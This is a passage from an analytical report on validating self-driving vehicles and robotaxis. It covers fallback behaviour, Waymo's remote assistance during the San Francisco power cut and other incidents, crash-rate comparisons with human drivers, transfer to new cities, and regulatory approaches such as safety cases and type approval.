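Whether a system should act on such an unreliable alarm depends on how much harm a stop would do. With the single detector, about one alarm in 106 is true. If stopping removes the danger completely, it is worthwhile only when continuing outside the domain would do more than 106 times as much expected harm as an unnecessary stop.

A metro can easily meet that condition, because a train that stops in its protected block after a false alarm usually loses only a few minutes. Stopping is not always best, though, since passengers on a burning train are usually safer at a station than in a tunnel. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so its fallback has to keep it flying, perhaps for an hour or more, and then land it in the same conditions that set off the alarm. The fallback can be a pilot or a simpler program, but engineers have to show that it works throughout that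 time.

A car can stop, but on a motorway other drivers may hit it, and on a city street stopping to protect a pedestrian may block an ambulance. Pulling over is often safer than stopping in the lane, but the car needs perception to find a gap and check for cyclists, and a perception problem may be why it has to stop.

The SAE vocabulary leaves much of this open. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith says he has spent four years asking for a "floor" under the definition of minimal risk condition. He writes that a car that simply pauses in an active lane while waiting for remote help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3 rather than level 4, the usual label for robotaxis.

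### Remote assistance and the queue

Robotaxi companies also use people as a fallback. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that its remote assistants do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. An assistant answers a specific request from the car, and the driving software can accept or reject the advice. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

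This arrangement works only if few cars need help at once. Waymo's fleet drives over 4 million miles a week, so at an assumed average of 15 mph, about 1,600 cars are moving at any moment. If they all used the detector from the table and sent every false alarm to an assistant, each assistant would receive a request about every 44 seconds. Waymo's real request rate must be low enough for its staff to manage in normal conditions.

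A shared cause can change that rate within minutes. Let N cars share c assistants, let each request take s minutes to answer, and let a car drive for D minutes between requests. When all the assistants are busy, each car receives an answer once every N × s/c minutes. It drives for D of those minutes and stands still for the rest:

standing time per request = N × s/c − D

Suppose 800 cars share 20 assistants and each answer takes a minute. If each car needs help only every two hours, there are fewer than seven requests a minute, and the assistants can answer 20. If a power cut then turns off the traffic lights, and each car needs help after five minutes of driving, the formula shows that each car stands still for 40 − 5 = 35 minutes for every five it drives. About 700 of the 800 cars are therefore stationary at any moment. Doubling the staff would still leave about 600 stationary, and preventing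 a queue would take about 133 assistants.

The real result could be worse than this simple model predicts. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so assistants may have to free cars in a particular order. A system that treats each car separately may not find that order. He also points out that a power cut could interrupt wireless communications, and then more assistants would not help.

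A remote assistant can also give bad advice. Senator Markey's office asked seven companies about remote assistance, and all of them claimed that their driving systems would ignore dangerous advice. The office argues that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this claim.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Some Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights, and others stopped in the middle of junctions.

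Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission in a filing that its cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, but may ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed and wait for an answer. At about 5 p.m., these requests began to rise far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

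The filing lists 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside assistance. In more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car later continued by itself. In the others, staff or emergency workers retrieved it. Waymo says the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, later wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it appears to have used the number of stops as the number of cars.

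SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written on behalf of the city's emergency services as well, gives their side:

- A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.
- Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a working fire. A dispatcher who called Waymo's emergency hotline was still on hold ten minutes later.
- Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold.
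- Seven reports described Waymo cars blocking public transport, in one case for 41 minutes.

The city identified 42 incidents with automated cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because ending the rides did not clear the cars from the streets. SFMTA says it cannot cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut in its records, and believes busy staff left many incidents unrecorded.

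Detection worked fairly well that night. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. The fallback failed because it depended on an assistant promptly answering the cars' confirmation requests. Waymo had introduced these requests during its early deployment and acknowledged that they needed refining to match its current scale. At a hearing in March 2026, a company representative said that Waymo "did not perform well", according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Representatives declined to say how long cars had obstructed traffic.

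Waymo has since added an alert for surges in requests about dark signals, and can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer of these requests. In the queue example, the original 20 assistants would be enough if cars drove for 50 minutes between requests instead of five. But with fewer confirmations, safety depends more on the car's decisions. Even if all 7,000 crossings had been free of dangerous mistakes, the zero-failure bound would support only a dangerous-mistake rate below about one in 2,300 crossings, and that rate would include crossings that people had confirmed.

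### The gridlock of 4 July 2026

The next mass stoppage had a different cause. Several robotaxis stalled in traffic lanes as crowds left San Francisco's Independence Day fireworks, which had drawn more than 100,000 people to the waterfront, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. The congestion also trapped shuttle buses. Some of the robotaxis ran out of battery power, and some took three to four hours to remove because tow trucks could not get through either. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars were stranded and that nobody was injured.

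A car can easily detect that its battery is running low, but it then needs a clear road to a charger or a parking space. In the gridlock, the congestion that trapped the cars also delayed their rescue. The cars' own behaviour worsened the congestion in at least one place. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes a line of robotaxis that waited behind a disabled one instead of driving around it, with a long queue of other traffic behind them.

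Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion" and said its roadside team had worked quickly with the authorities to clear the vehicles. Its cars were not the only cause. Barmann (2026), in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*, also points to the number of private cars. Uber, a competitor, blamed Waymo for key obstructions in a letter to the city.

San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked the state to require companies to keep disabled cars out of traffic lanes and to show through testing that their vehicles can handle large public events. Waymo replied that its cars had successfully served other big events, including World Cup games, according to News Anyway.

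### Emergency scenes inside the domain

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless cars about what he called a clear pattern of interference with police and other emergency workers. In the letter, NHTSA (2026) describes cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". He announced meetings with developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

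The letter does not name a company. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) describes Waymo as the obvious target and reports that the company declined to comment. A week after the letter, NHTSA had not opened a formal safety investigation into the issue.

A functional insufficiency is a weakness in what a system can do, not a broken part. One example is a self-driving car that cannot respond correctly at a fire scene. A monitor that checks only the written ODD would not detect this weakness, because fire engines and traffic cones are ordinary in a city. An out-of-distribution detector might also miss it if the training data contained many of both. The car has to recognize that the usual rules no longer apply and, for instance, reverse out of a street when a firefighter waves it back.

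Stopping is also often the wrong response at a fire, where the crew needs the space. SFMTA says that when a robotaxi is in their way, firefighters try to direct it with hand signals and, if that fails, contact the company through the car's speaker and microphone. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it may release the controls, and a firefighter has to leave the emergency to drive the car away.

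## What does the robotaxi record show, and does it hold in a new city?

Robotaxis have now driven far enough for crash records to supply evidence that proofs, simulations and monitors cannot. On city streets, Waymo's cars have been in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. They haven't driven enough miles to show the same for deaths, and they have repeatedly mishandled situations that barely affect the crash rate. The record is a good guide to a new city only if the cars will meet much the same situations there, about as often.

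### Crashes over 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares their crash rates with those of average human drivers over the same distance. It counts its own crashes from the reports that operators must file with NHTSA. The human rates come from police records and official mileage estimates for the same counties, limited to passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. Waymo weights the human rates towards the districts where its cars drive most, because busy districts usually have more crashes per mile.

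| Crash outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 (0.002–0.03) | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |

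The counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages, and the intervals are calculated from those counts. The intervals account for random variation but not for errors in the human benchmark.

The reduction in injury crashes has stayed similar as the fleet has grown. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) found a reduction of 80 per cent over 7.1 million miles. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports a reduction of 79 per cent over 56.7 million miles. Both figures come from peer-reviewed studies by Waymo's researchers. The totals overlap because each includes the earlier miles, but most of the 271 million miles are new.

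The second of these studies, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), divided crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction in number was in injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, which were 96 per cent less frequent than in the human benchmark (95 per cent interval 87 to 99). No type was significantly more frequent. In Waymo's latest figures, the cars had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at junctions where human drivers would have had 404. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 injury crashes against an expected 169.

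These rates depend on mileage that Waymo reports itself. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) partly checks them without using mileage, by comparing the share of crashes of each type. If junction crashes fall by more than crashes overall, they should make up a smaller share of the total, and the two approaches agree on this. The check cannot show whether the overall rate is right, because a fleet could crash twice as often with the same mix of crashes.

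### The insurance institute's comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, tried to count only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the written descriptions in crash reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies filed from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents that were not crashes, which left 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). They judged 22 per cent of these serious enough to report to the police. An airbag deployment was always enough for a crash to count, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene usually was not.

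The researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company disclosed its driverless mileage. Waymo had 64 reportable driverless crashes in about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive reports rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68 per cent lower. Allowing only for chance, the interval for that reduction is about 60 to 76 per cent.

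The researchers had to judge which crashes were reportable, which adds uncertainty but probably not enough to reverse the result. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes, about 139 more than the researchers counted. To close that gap, they would have had to wrongly exclude that many Waymo crashes, equal to about a quarter of the 577 crashes they excluded across all companies, including crashes with a safety driver.

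The study is independent of Waymo's analysis but not of its data, because it uses the same mileage and the same crash reports. The two also disagree sharply about individual cities:

| City | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Reduction in injury crashes (Waymo, to June 2026) | Reduction in police-reportable crashes (IIHS, 2021–2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
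| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 4% increase, small sample |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | Not studied |

Among the four cities that both sources cover, San Francisco has the largest crash reduction in Waymo's figures, but a much smaller one than Phoenix or Los Angeles in the IIHS study. The two sources count different crashes over different years. Waymo also gives more weight to busy districts, which may raise its human crash rate for San Francisco. The IIHS human crash rate would be too low if drivers there report fewer minor crashes to the police. Neither source shows which explanation matters most.

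Waymo's injury rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does. A claim that its cars are "90 per cent safer" than a city's human drivers therefore depends heavily on who those drivers are and how well the police record their crashes.

### Disputes over the human benchmark

Most crashes involving human drivers never reach a police database, while robotaxi companies have strong legal reasons to report theirs. Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to account for this, assuming that police miss 32 per cent of injury crashes. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers would be 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo does not correct the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, and it acknowledges that underreporting may differ from city to city.

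Comparisons can also confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles driven but one crashed vehicle per 100. American police recorded about 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 figure would make it look nearly twice as bad as it is.

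Critics say the average driver is too easy a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. If impaired drivers caused a third of injury crashes while driving 2 per cent of the miles, removing them would lower the human injury-crash rate by about 32 per cent, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82 to about 74 per cent. Comparing Waymo only with drivers of newer cars changes the result less. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models.

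Robotaxis also travel without passengers for part of the day, when there is nobody inside to injure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists this among the limits of the IIHS study. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes have fallen by 82 per cent, the same as injury crashes. This is a good reply, but empty trips could still have a smaller effect on the injury figures.

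Another dispute concerns the people who help the cars remotely. Waymo says that remote assistance has always been part of its design and that an independent audit found its programme in line with industry practice. Crash rates measure the safety of the cars and their assistants together, which is what matters to the public. But this means the record supports only a service with enough assistants, and provides little evidence about how the same cars would perform in an event like the San Francisco power cut.

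### Too few miles to settle deaths

At the American average of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human driving over the distance Waymo has covered would involve about three deaths. If nobody had died in the fleet's crashes, that distance would be just enough, by the zero-failure bound, to show a death rate no worse than average. But in January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and a person died. The benchmark counts crashes regardless of fault, so Waymo's count has to include this one.

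The test requires about 430 million miles with one death and about 570 million with two. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would reach the lower figure in the spring of 2027. The national rate is only a rough standard, because it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo has published local benchmarks for fatal crashes but says it hasn't yet driven enough miles to detect a difference from them.

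Three crashes fell in the "serious injury or death" category, compared with an expected 58, which shows that severe crashes are rarer. Deaths are probably rarer too, but that is an inference. A fault that seldom causes a crash, but usually kills someone when it does, could leave the injury statistics almost unchanged.

Waymo also cites simulations based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is evidence that the software would avoid mistakes human drivers make, but reconstructions of human crashes cannot reveal mistakes that only the software would make.

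### Failures behind the averages

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car tried to pull over, as its rules required after a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), trapped underneath.

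The software had lost track of a person it could no longer detect properly, and its fallback of moving to the roadside then made her injuries worse. That fallback is safe only if nobody is under the car. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

In its recall notice, Cruise estimated that a similar crash might occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drives 5 million miles has a 61 to 95 per cent chance of having no such crash. A developer would need either luck or a scenario catalogue that included a person under the car to find the fault before it hurt someone.

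School buses are a different case, because any list of American road conditions would include them. Drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, Austin's school district counted 19 times that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped buses. Waymo changed its software and in December recalled more than 3,000 cars, but the district reported further violations after the update. The law exists because a child may step out, but a car that passes a bus without hitting a child adds nothing to the injury rate.

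Waymo also recalled more than 1,200 cars in 2025 after minor crashes into obstacles, and about 3,800 in early May 2026 after some drove onto flooded roads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). Later that month, another car stopped in flood water in Atlanta. Waymo then suspended service there and in San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather, as SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026) reports.

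A recall of robotaxis is usually a software update, so a company can correct a fault in every car within days. Until then, every car has the same fault, so a thousand cars might all misjudge a flooded road in the same way, unlike a thousand human drivers.

### Two withdrawals from the freeways

Waymo's move onto freeways tested whether its experience on city streets would carry over to another kind of road. In May 2026, a passenger in the Bay Area posted a video and said his robotaxi had driven through cones and past construction trucks at high speed, with police behind it. SFist reported that a second video showed a remote operator taking over before this began. Waymo's remote assistants are only supposed to advise the cars, so the operator's role is unclear.

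Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its markets. It said its cars safely passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Waymo was preparing to return to Bay Area freeways at the end of July, after a recall and a software update for construction and road closures.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone on a Bay Area freeway. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company also suspended freeway rides in its other markets.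 Waymo said the construction-zone encounters had caused no collisions or injuries. It continued freeway tests with people at the wheel.

Waymo's figure of 10,000 passages a day would give about a million between the planned return and 5 November. Three intrusions in a million passages is a low rate, but the figure probably includes city streets, where most of the cars drive, so the rate in freeway zones may be far higher. The three intrusions are also closer to one repeated failure than to three independent ones, because the cars entered the same closed area with the same software. Because nobody was hit, all three would count as successes in a table of injury crashes.

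The repeated failure is more troubling for validation than a single incident would be, because Waymo knew about the hazard in May, withdrew the cars, changed the software and tested it before the cars returned. The department described the November intrusions as similar to incidents on 18 May. The tests either left out the conditions that caused the new failures or did not reproduce them accurately enough. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes an interview in which Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco said the cars remain safer than human drivers but often fail to understand context.

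### The same software in a wetter city

A new city also brings a new operational profile. Suppose a car fails 0.5 times per million miles in dry conditions and 10 times per million on rainy nights. If rainy nights make up a share w of its driving, the overall rate is:

rate = (1 − w) × 0.5 + w × 10

In a dry city where w is 1 per cent, the car fails about 0.6 times per million miles. In a wet city where w is 20 per cent, it fails 2.4 times per million, four times as often. A company that knows the failure rate in each condition can predict this increase by reweighting its results to match the new city's mix of conditions.

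The failure rate on rainy nights is hard to estimate. If the company has driven 10 million miles in the dry city, only 100,000 of them were on rainy nights, and it would expect one failure in those miles. One failure in 100,000 miles is compatible with any rate from about 0.25 to 56 per million. The prediction for the wet city therefore ranges from 0.45 to 11.5 failures per million miles, even though the dry city's overall rate looks well established.

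Reweighting cannot estimate the failure rate in conditions the car has never driven in. Waymo says that the cities behind its crash statistics have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its figures nor the human benchmark include snow. It now offers rides in Denver, where it snows every winter. If 5 per cent of driving there were in snow and the failure rate in other conditions were 0.5 per million, the overall rate would be 0.5 with the same rate in snow, but about 5.5 with a rate of 100 in snow. Waymo could not tell these cases apart by driving more in Phoenix.

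The record has a similar gap for freeways, which Waymo excludes from its comparison because it has too little mileage on them. Analysts have also noted that the cars drive only on roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). A new city therefore needs a new map, and the crash record from earlier cities cannot show whether that map is accurate.

### Pooling evidence across cities and software

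Insurers have to set a price before a robotaxi has any record in a city. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, adapts a standard actuarial method to this problem. It combines a city's own crash rate with the average of all cities:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate

The weight Z rises towards 1 as evidence from the city accumulates. In the paper's figures, Austin has 10.15 reported crashes per million miles, the average is 5.59, and Z is 0.115 because Austin has little mileage. The estimate for Austin is 0.115 × 10.15 + 0.885 × 5.59, or about 6.1 crashes per million miles. These rates are much higher than the injury rates above because they include very minor crashes.

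The mileage behind them needs care. Jang had no mileage by city for the period from June 2025 to April 2026, so the paper divides an estimated 116 million miles according to each city's share of all Waymo's earlier driving. That gives too much to Phoenix, where the service is oldest, and too little to Austin. Dividing the same total by the miles each city added in the first half of 2026 changes the picture:

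| City | Crashes | Rate per million miles, Jang's division | Rate per million miles, 2026 division |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 6.98 | 7.0 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 2.90 | 4.5 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 7.23 | 5.0 |
| Austin | 74 | 10.15 | 5.7 |

The highest rate is now about 1.5 times the lowest, not 3.5. The true figures probably lie between the two columns, since the period also includes half of 2025. If the smaller spread is more accurate, experience in one of these cities is a better guide to the others than it appears from the paper's figures.

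For a city with no robotaxi record, Jang adds a measure of its similarity to cities that have one. A neural network compares small areas of each city by their roads, land use, population and past human crashes, and the model gives more weight to experience from similar places. By this measure, Miami and Boston are most like San Francisco, and Denver is most like Austin. The features reflect snow only as far as it affected the human crash records.

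The predictions remain very uncertain. For Miami, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, a 250-fold range. The middle estimates for the three cities, between 0.68 and 1.18, also look far too low compared with the observed average of 5.59, probably because they leave out the effect of the software version. In the fitted model, the most common version multiplies the crash rate by about six.

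Jang tested the method by hiding each of the four cities in turn and predicting its crashes from the other three. Predictions that used similarity between cities were no better than those that treated the cities as interchangeable. In simulations where similarity did matter, the test needed about 12 cities to detect the benefit reliably. Nobody can yet tell from such data which features make one city useful for predicting crashes in another.

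Software changes cause a related problem, because combining results from different versions can hide a bad update. Waymo combines all its versions because splitting the record would leave fewer miles for each, and it points out that recent versions account for much of the total. About 35 per cent of the miles in the four older cities date from the first half of 2026. Suppose the injury rate had been 0.6 per million miles until then and had doubled to 1.2. The combined rate would be 0.81, still 79 per cent below the human rate, so the headline figure would hardly change. Separate results for each six months would reveal the increase, but with wider intervals.

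### Entering a city in stages

Operators limit the risk of entering a new place by expanding in steps. They map the streets, drive them with a person at the wheel, remove that person, and then gradually admit passengers and enlarge the area. Waymo says it assesses every new software configuration against acceptance criteria for the vehicle, its driving behaviour and its operation, and makes a safety case before release. After release, it uses the crash record to check whether this process worked.

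On this view, confidence in a new city comes from the process that approved the earlier ones. If success means fewer injury crashes than human drivers, then success in five cities, with no other evidence, gives a 6/7 chance (86 per cent) of success in the sixth, by the rule that Littlewood and Strigini applied to development methods. The rule assumes that the sixth city is no more unusual than the others. The freeways show that an assumption like this can fail when the next step is a different kind of road.

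Driving in the new city can replace some of that assumption with evidence. The zero-failure bound gives the distance a fleet would have to cover there without a crash of each kind to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it does better than human drivers:

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Airbag deployed | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
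| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.011 | 272 million |

A new service can reach the first figure fairly quickly, although a car with Waymo's average injury rate would have only a 59 per cent chance of covering that distance without an injury. Reaching the third takes much longer. In Atlanta, Waymo reports a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes after 8.6 million miles, but average human drivers would have had about a 15 per cent chance of having no serious crashes over the same distance.

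The main objection to this evidence is that it arrives after deployment. People in the new city share the road with the car while the company finds out how well it drives there, and most of them never agreed to take part. Waymo cites a RAND study in which deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting for much better ones. That argument applies once there is good reason to think the car is safer on the roads in question. In a city with snow or on a freeway with moving construction zones, the early driving has to provide that reason. A safety driver can reduce the risk in the meantime but cannot remove it. The test car in the Tempe collision had a safety driver on board.

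## What do regulators accept where proof is unavailable?

Long before a driverless system has enough service history to show whether it is safe, regulators have to decide whether it may carry the public. They may require that the developer followed prescribed methods, that the system passed set tests, or that reviewers accept a written argument for its safety. They may also allow the system into service and judge it by its record there. Regulators rely mostly on methods and tests in narrow domains, and depend much more on written arguments and evidence from service in wide ones.

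### Prescribed methods on the railway

Three European standards cover how to show that railway signalling is safe. EN 50126 sets out the life cycle, from defining the system and its hazards to taking it out of service. EN 50128 covers software, and its 2023 successor, EN 50716, keeps the same general approach. EN 50129 covers the safety case for the whole signalling system. An independent assessor reviews the evidence before the system enters service.

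Nobody can test software for the 3 billion hours that the strict end of SIL 4 would require, so the software standard rates development techniques instead. For each safety integrity level, a technique may be mandatory, highly recommended, recommended or not recommended. Formal methods such as B are recommended at SIL 1 and 2 and highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4. The developer chooses a permitted combination and traces every requirement through the design and code to a test. This approach assumes that software developed with such care fails rarely enough, and decades of service support that assumption for conventional code.

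A neural network doesn't fit this scheme. Engineers cannot trace the requirement "detect a person on the track" to particular learned numbers. Test coverage also loses its meaning. The standard encourages testers to run every statement in a program, but the program that evaluates a network is mostly a short loop of multiplications and additions, and a single image may run nearly all of it. Testers could therefore report almost full coverage without knowing which people the network misses. For these reasons, the railway standards offer no route for learned obstacle detection, even if one rejects the reading, cited by Haxthausen and colleagues, that they forbid it above SIL 1.

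European railway law, under Regulation 402/2013, lets a developer argue that a system is safe by following an accepted code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. For a driverless train on open track, no code of practice covers perception and few comparable systems are in use. The developer therefore has to estimate how often the train would miss an obstacle, and needs the evidence of independence that the freight train calculation lacked.

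### Fixed tests and an audit

Road vehicles in Europe and many other countries need type approval. A government authority, or a laboratory it appoints, examines samples of a new model before the manufacturer may sell it. This works well for a headlamp, because a few measurements show how bright it is and all copies are nearly identical.

UN Regulation 157 combines an audit with the motorway scenario tests described in the section on simulated testing. The laboratory chooses the exact speeds and distances, so the manufacturer cannot prepare for one known test. In the audit, the authority examines the manufacturer's hazard analysis, design documents and safety management.

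The audit is necessary because a few track tests can miss a serious weakness. A system that fails in 2 per cent of the cut-ins it should handle has a 67 per cent chance of passing 20 randomly chosen tests (0.98²⁰). The laboratory would need 149 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. Simulation can cover the cases between the track tests, but in a city somebody first has to argue that the list of scenarios is long enough.

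### The structure of a safety case

Several standards describe how to make that argument. UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the safety case for an autonomous product. It lists many topics that the developer must either address or explain omitting, and it requires an independent assessment. Because it doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe particular road tests, Haxthausen and colleagues could use it to evaluate a train.

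ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as when glare blinds a working camera. It sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer tries to make the known hazards safe and to find the unknown ones, then argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies this standard, and the older ISO 26262 on faults in electronics, to AI in vehicles. It adds work on the training data, such as specifying what they should contain and checking them against that specification.

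A much reduced safety case might start from the claim that a robotaxi poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians in one district. The developer divides this into smaller claims until each has evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | What the evidence depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The list of hazards is complete enough | Expert analysis and recorded driving | Unrecorded driving contains few new hazards |
| Perception misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 100,000 | No misses among 300,000 recorded pedestrians | The recordings include people who are hard to detect |
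| The car stops in time for every pedestrian it detects | A proof of the braking rule | The brakes and road surface perform as assumed |
| The car can stop safely if perception degrades | Simulation and track tests | The monitor raises an alarm and there is somewhere safe to stop |
| Engineers learn about problems in service | An audited reporting process | Somebody or something notices near misses |

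The third column can contain an unsupported claim. Suppose the developer collected the 300,000 pedestrians by searching its recordings for moments when the car's lidar registered a person. The collection would then exclude anyone the lidar missed. If the lidar and the network miss the same one pedestrian in every 10,000, the real miss rate is at least ten times the claimed limit, even if every number in the test report is correct. To detect the problem, an assessor would have to ask how the developer found the pedestrians, and then look for people in recordings where the car's sensors had reported nobody.

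UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that can show during service that a claim is false. One indicator might be the number of pedestrians the car first detects at less than 15 metres on a clear street. A rise would cast doubt on the perception claim before anyone was hurt, though the count would omit pedestrians the car never detects.

### Who judges the evidence, and when

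How much a safety case matters depends on who can reject it. Under type approval, an authority judges the evidence before the vehicle is sold. The United States instead uses self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the federal standards and the government can investigate afterwards.

| Rules | Main evidence | Who judges it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| European railway signalling standards | Prescribed methods and a safety case | Independent assessor and railway authority | Before service |
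| UN Regulation 157, motorway systems | Fixed tests and an audit | Approval authority | Before sale |
| UN Regulation 185, driverless vehicles | Safety case, audits and tests | Approval authority | Before sale, with reports from service |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, driverless vehicles | Tests and the manufacturer's safety documentation | Approval authority | Before sale, with reports from service |
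| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Evidence that the vehicle can drive safely and legally | Transport secretary and government agencies | Before use, with monitoring afterwards |
| US federal rules | The manufacturer's certification of the vehicle's equipment; reports of crashes and defects | The manufacturer, then NHTSA | Mostly after deployment |

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the rules require a vehicle to be at least as safe as a competent human driver and cover uses from motorways to complex city streets. The forum adopted two documents because countries belong to different treaties. Regulation 185 is for countries that use UN type approvals. A parallel global technical regulation is for countries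 with other systems, including the United States, and each of those countries decides what to adopt into its own law.

Japan's representative explained, in a session report published in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), that the two documents rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reports than on pass-or-fail tests. The law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft technical regulation, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), found general requirements but no numerical limits. One requirement is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". The manufacturer has to describe the operational design domain and argue that any remaining risk is not "unreasonable". Independent auditors must periodically review the manufacturer's safety management, and the authority can demand more tests.

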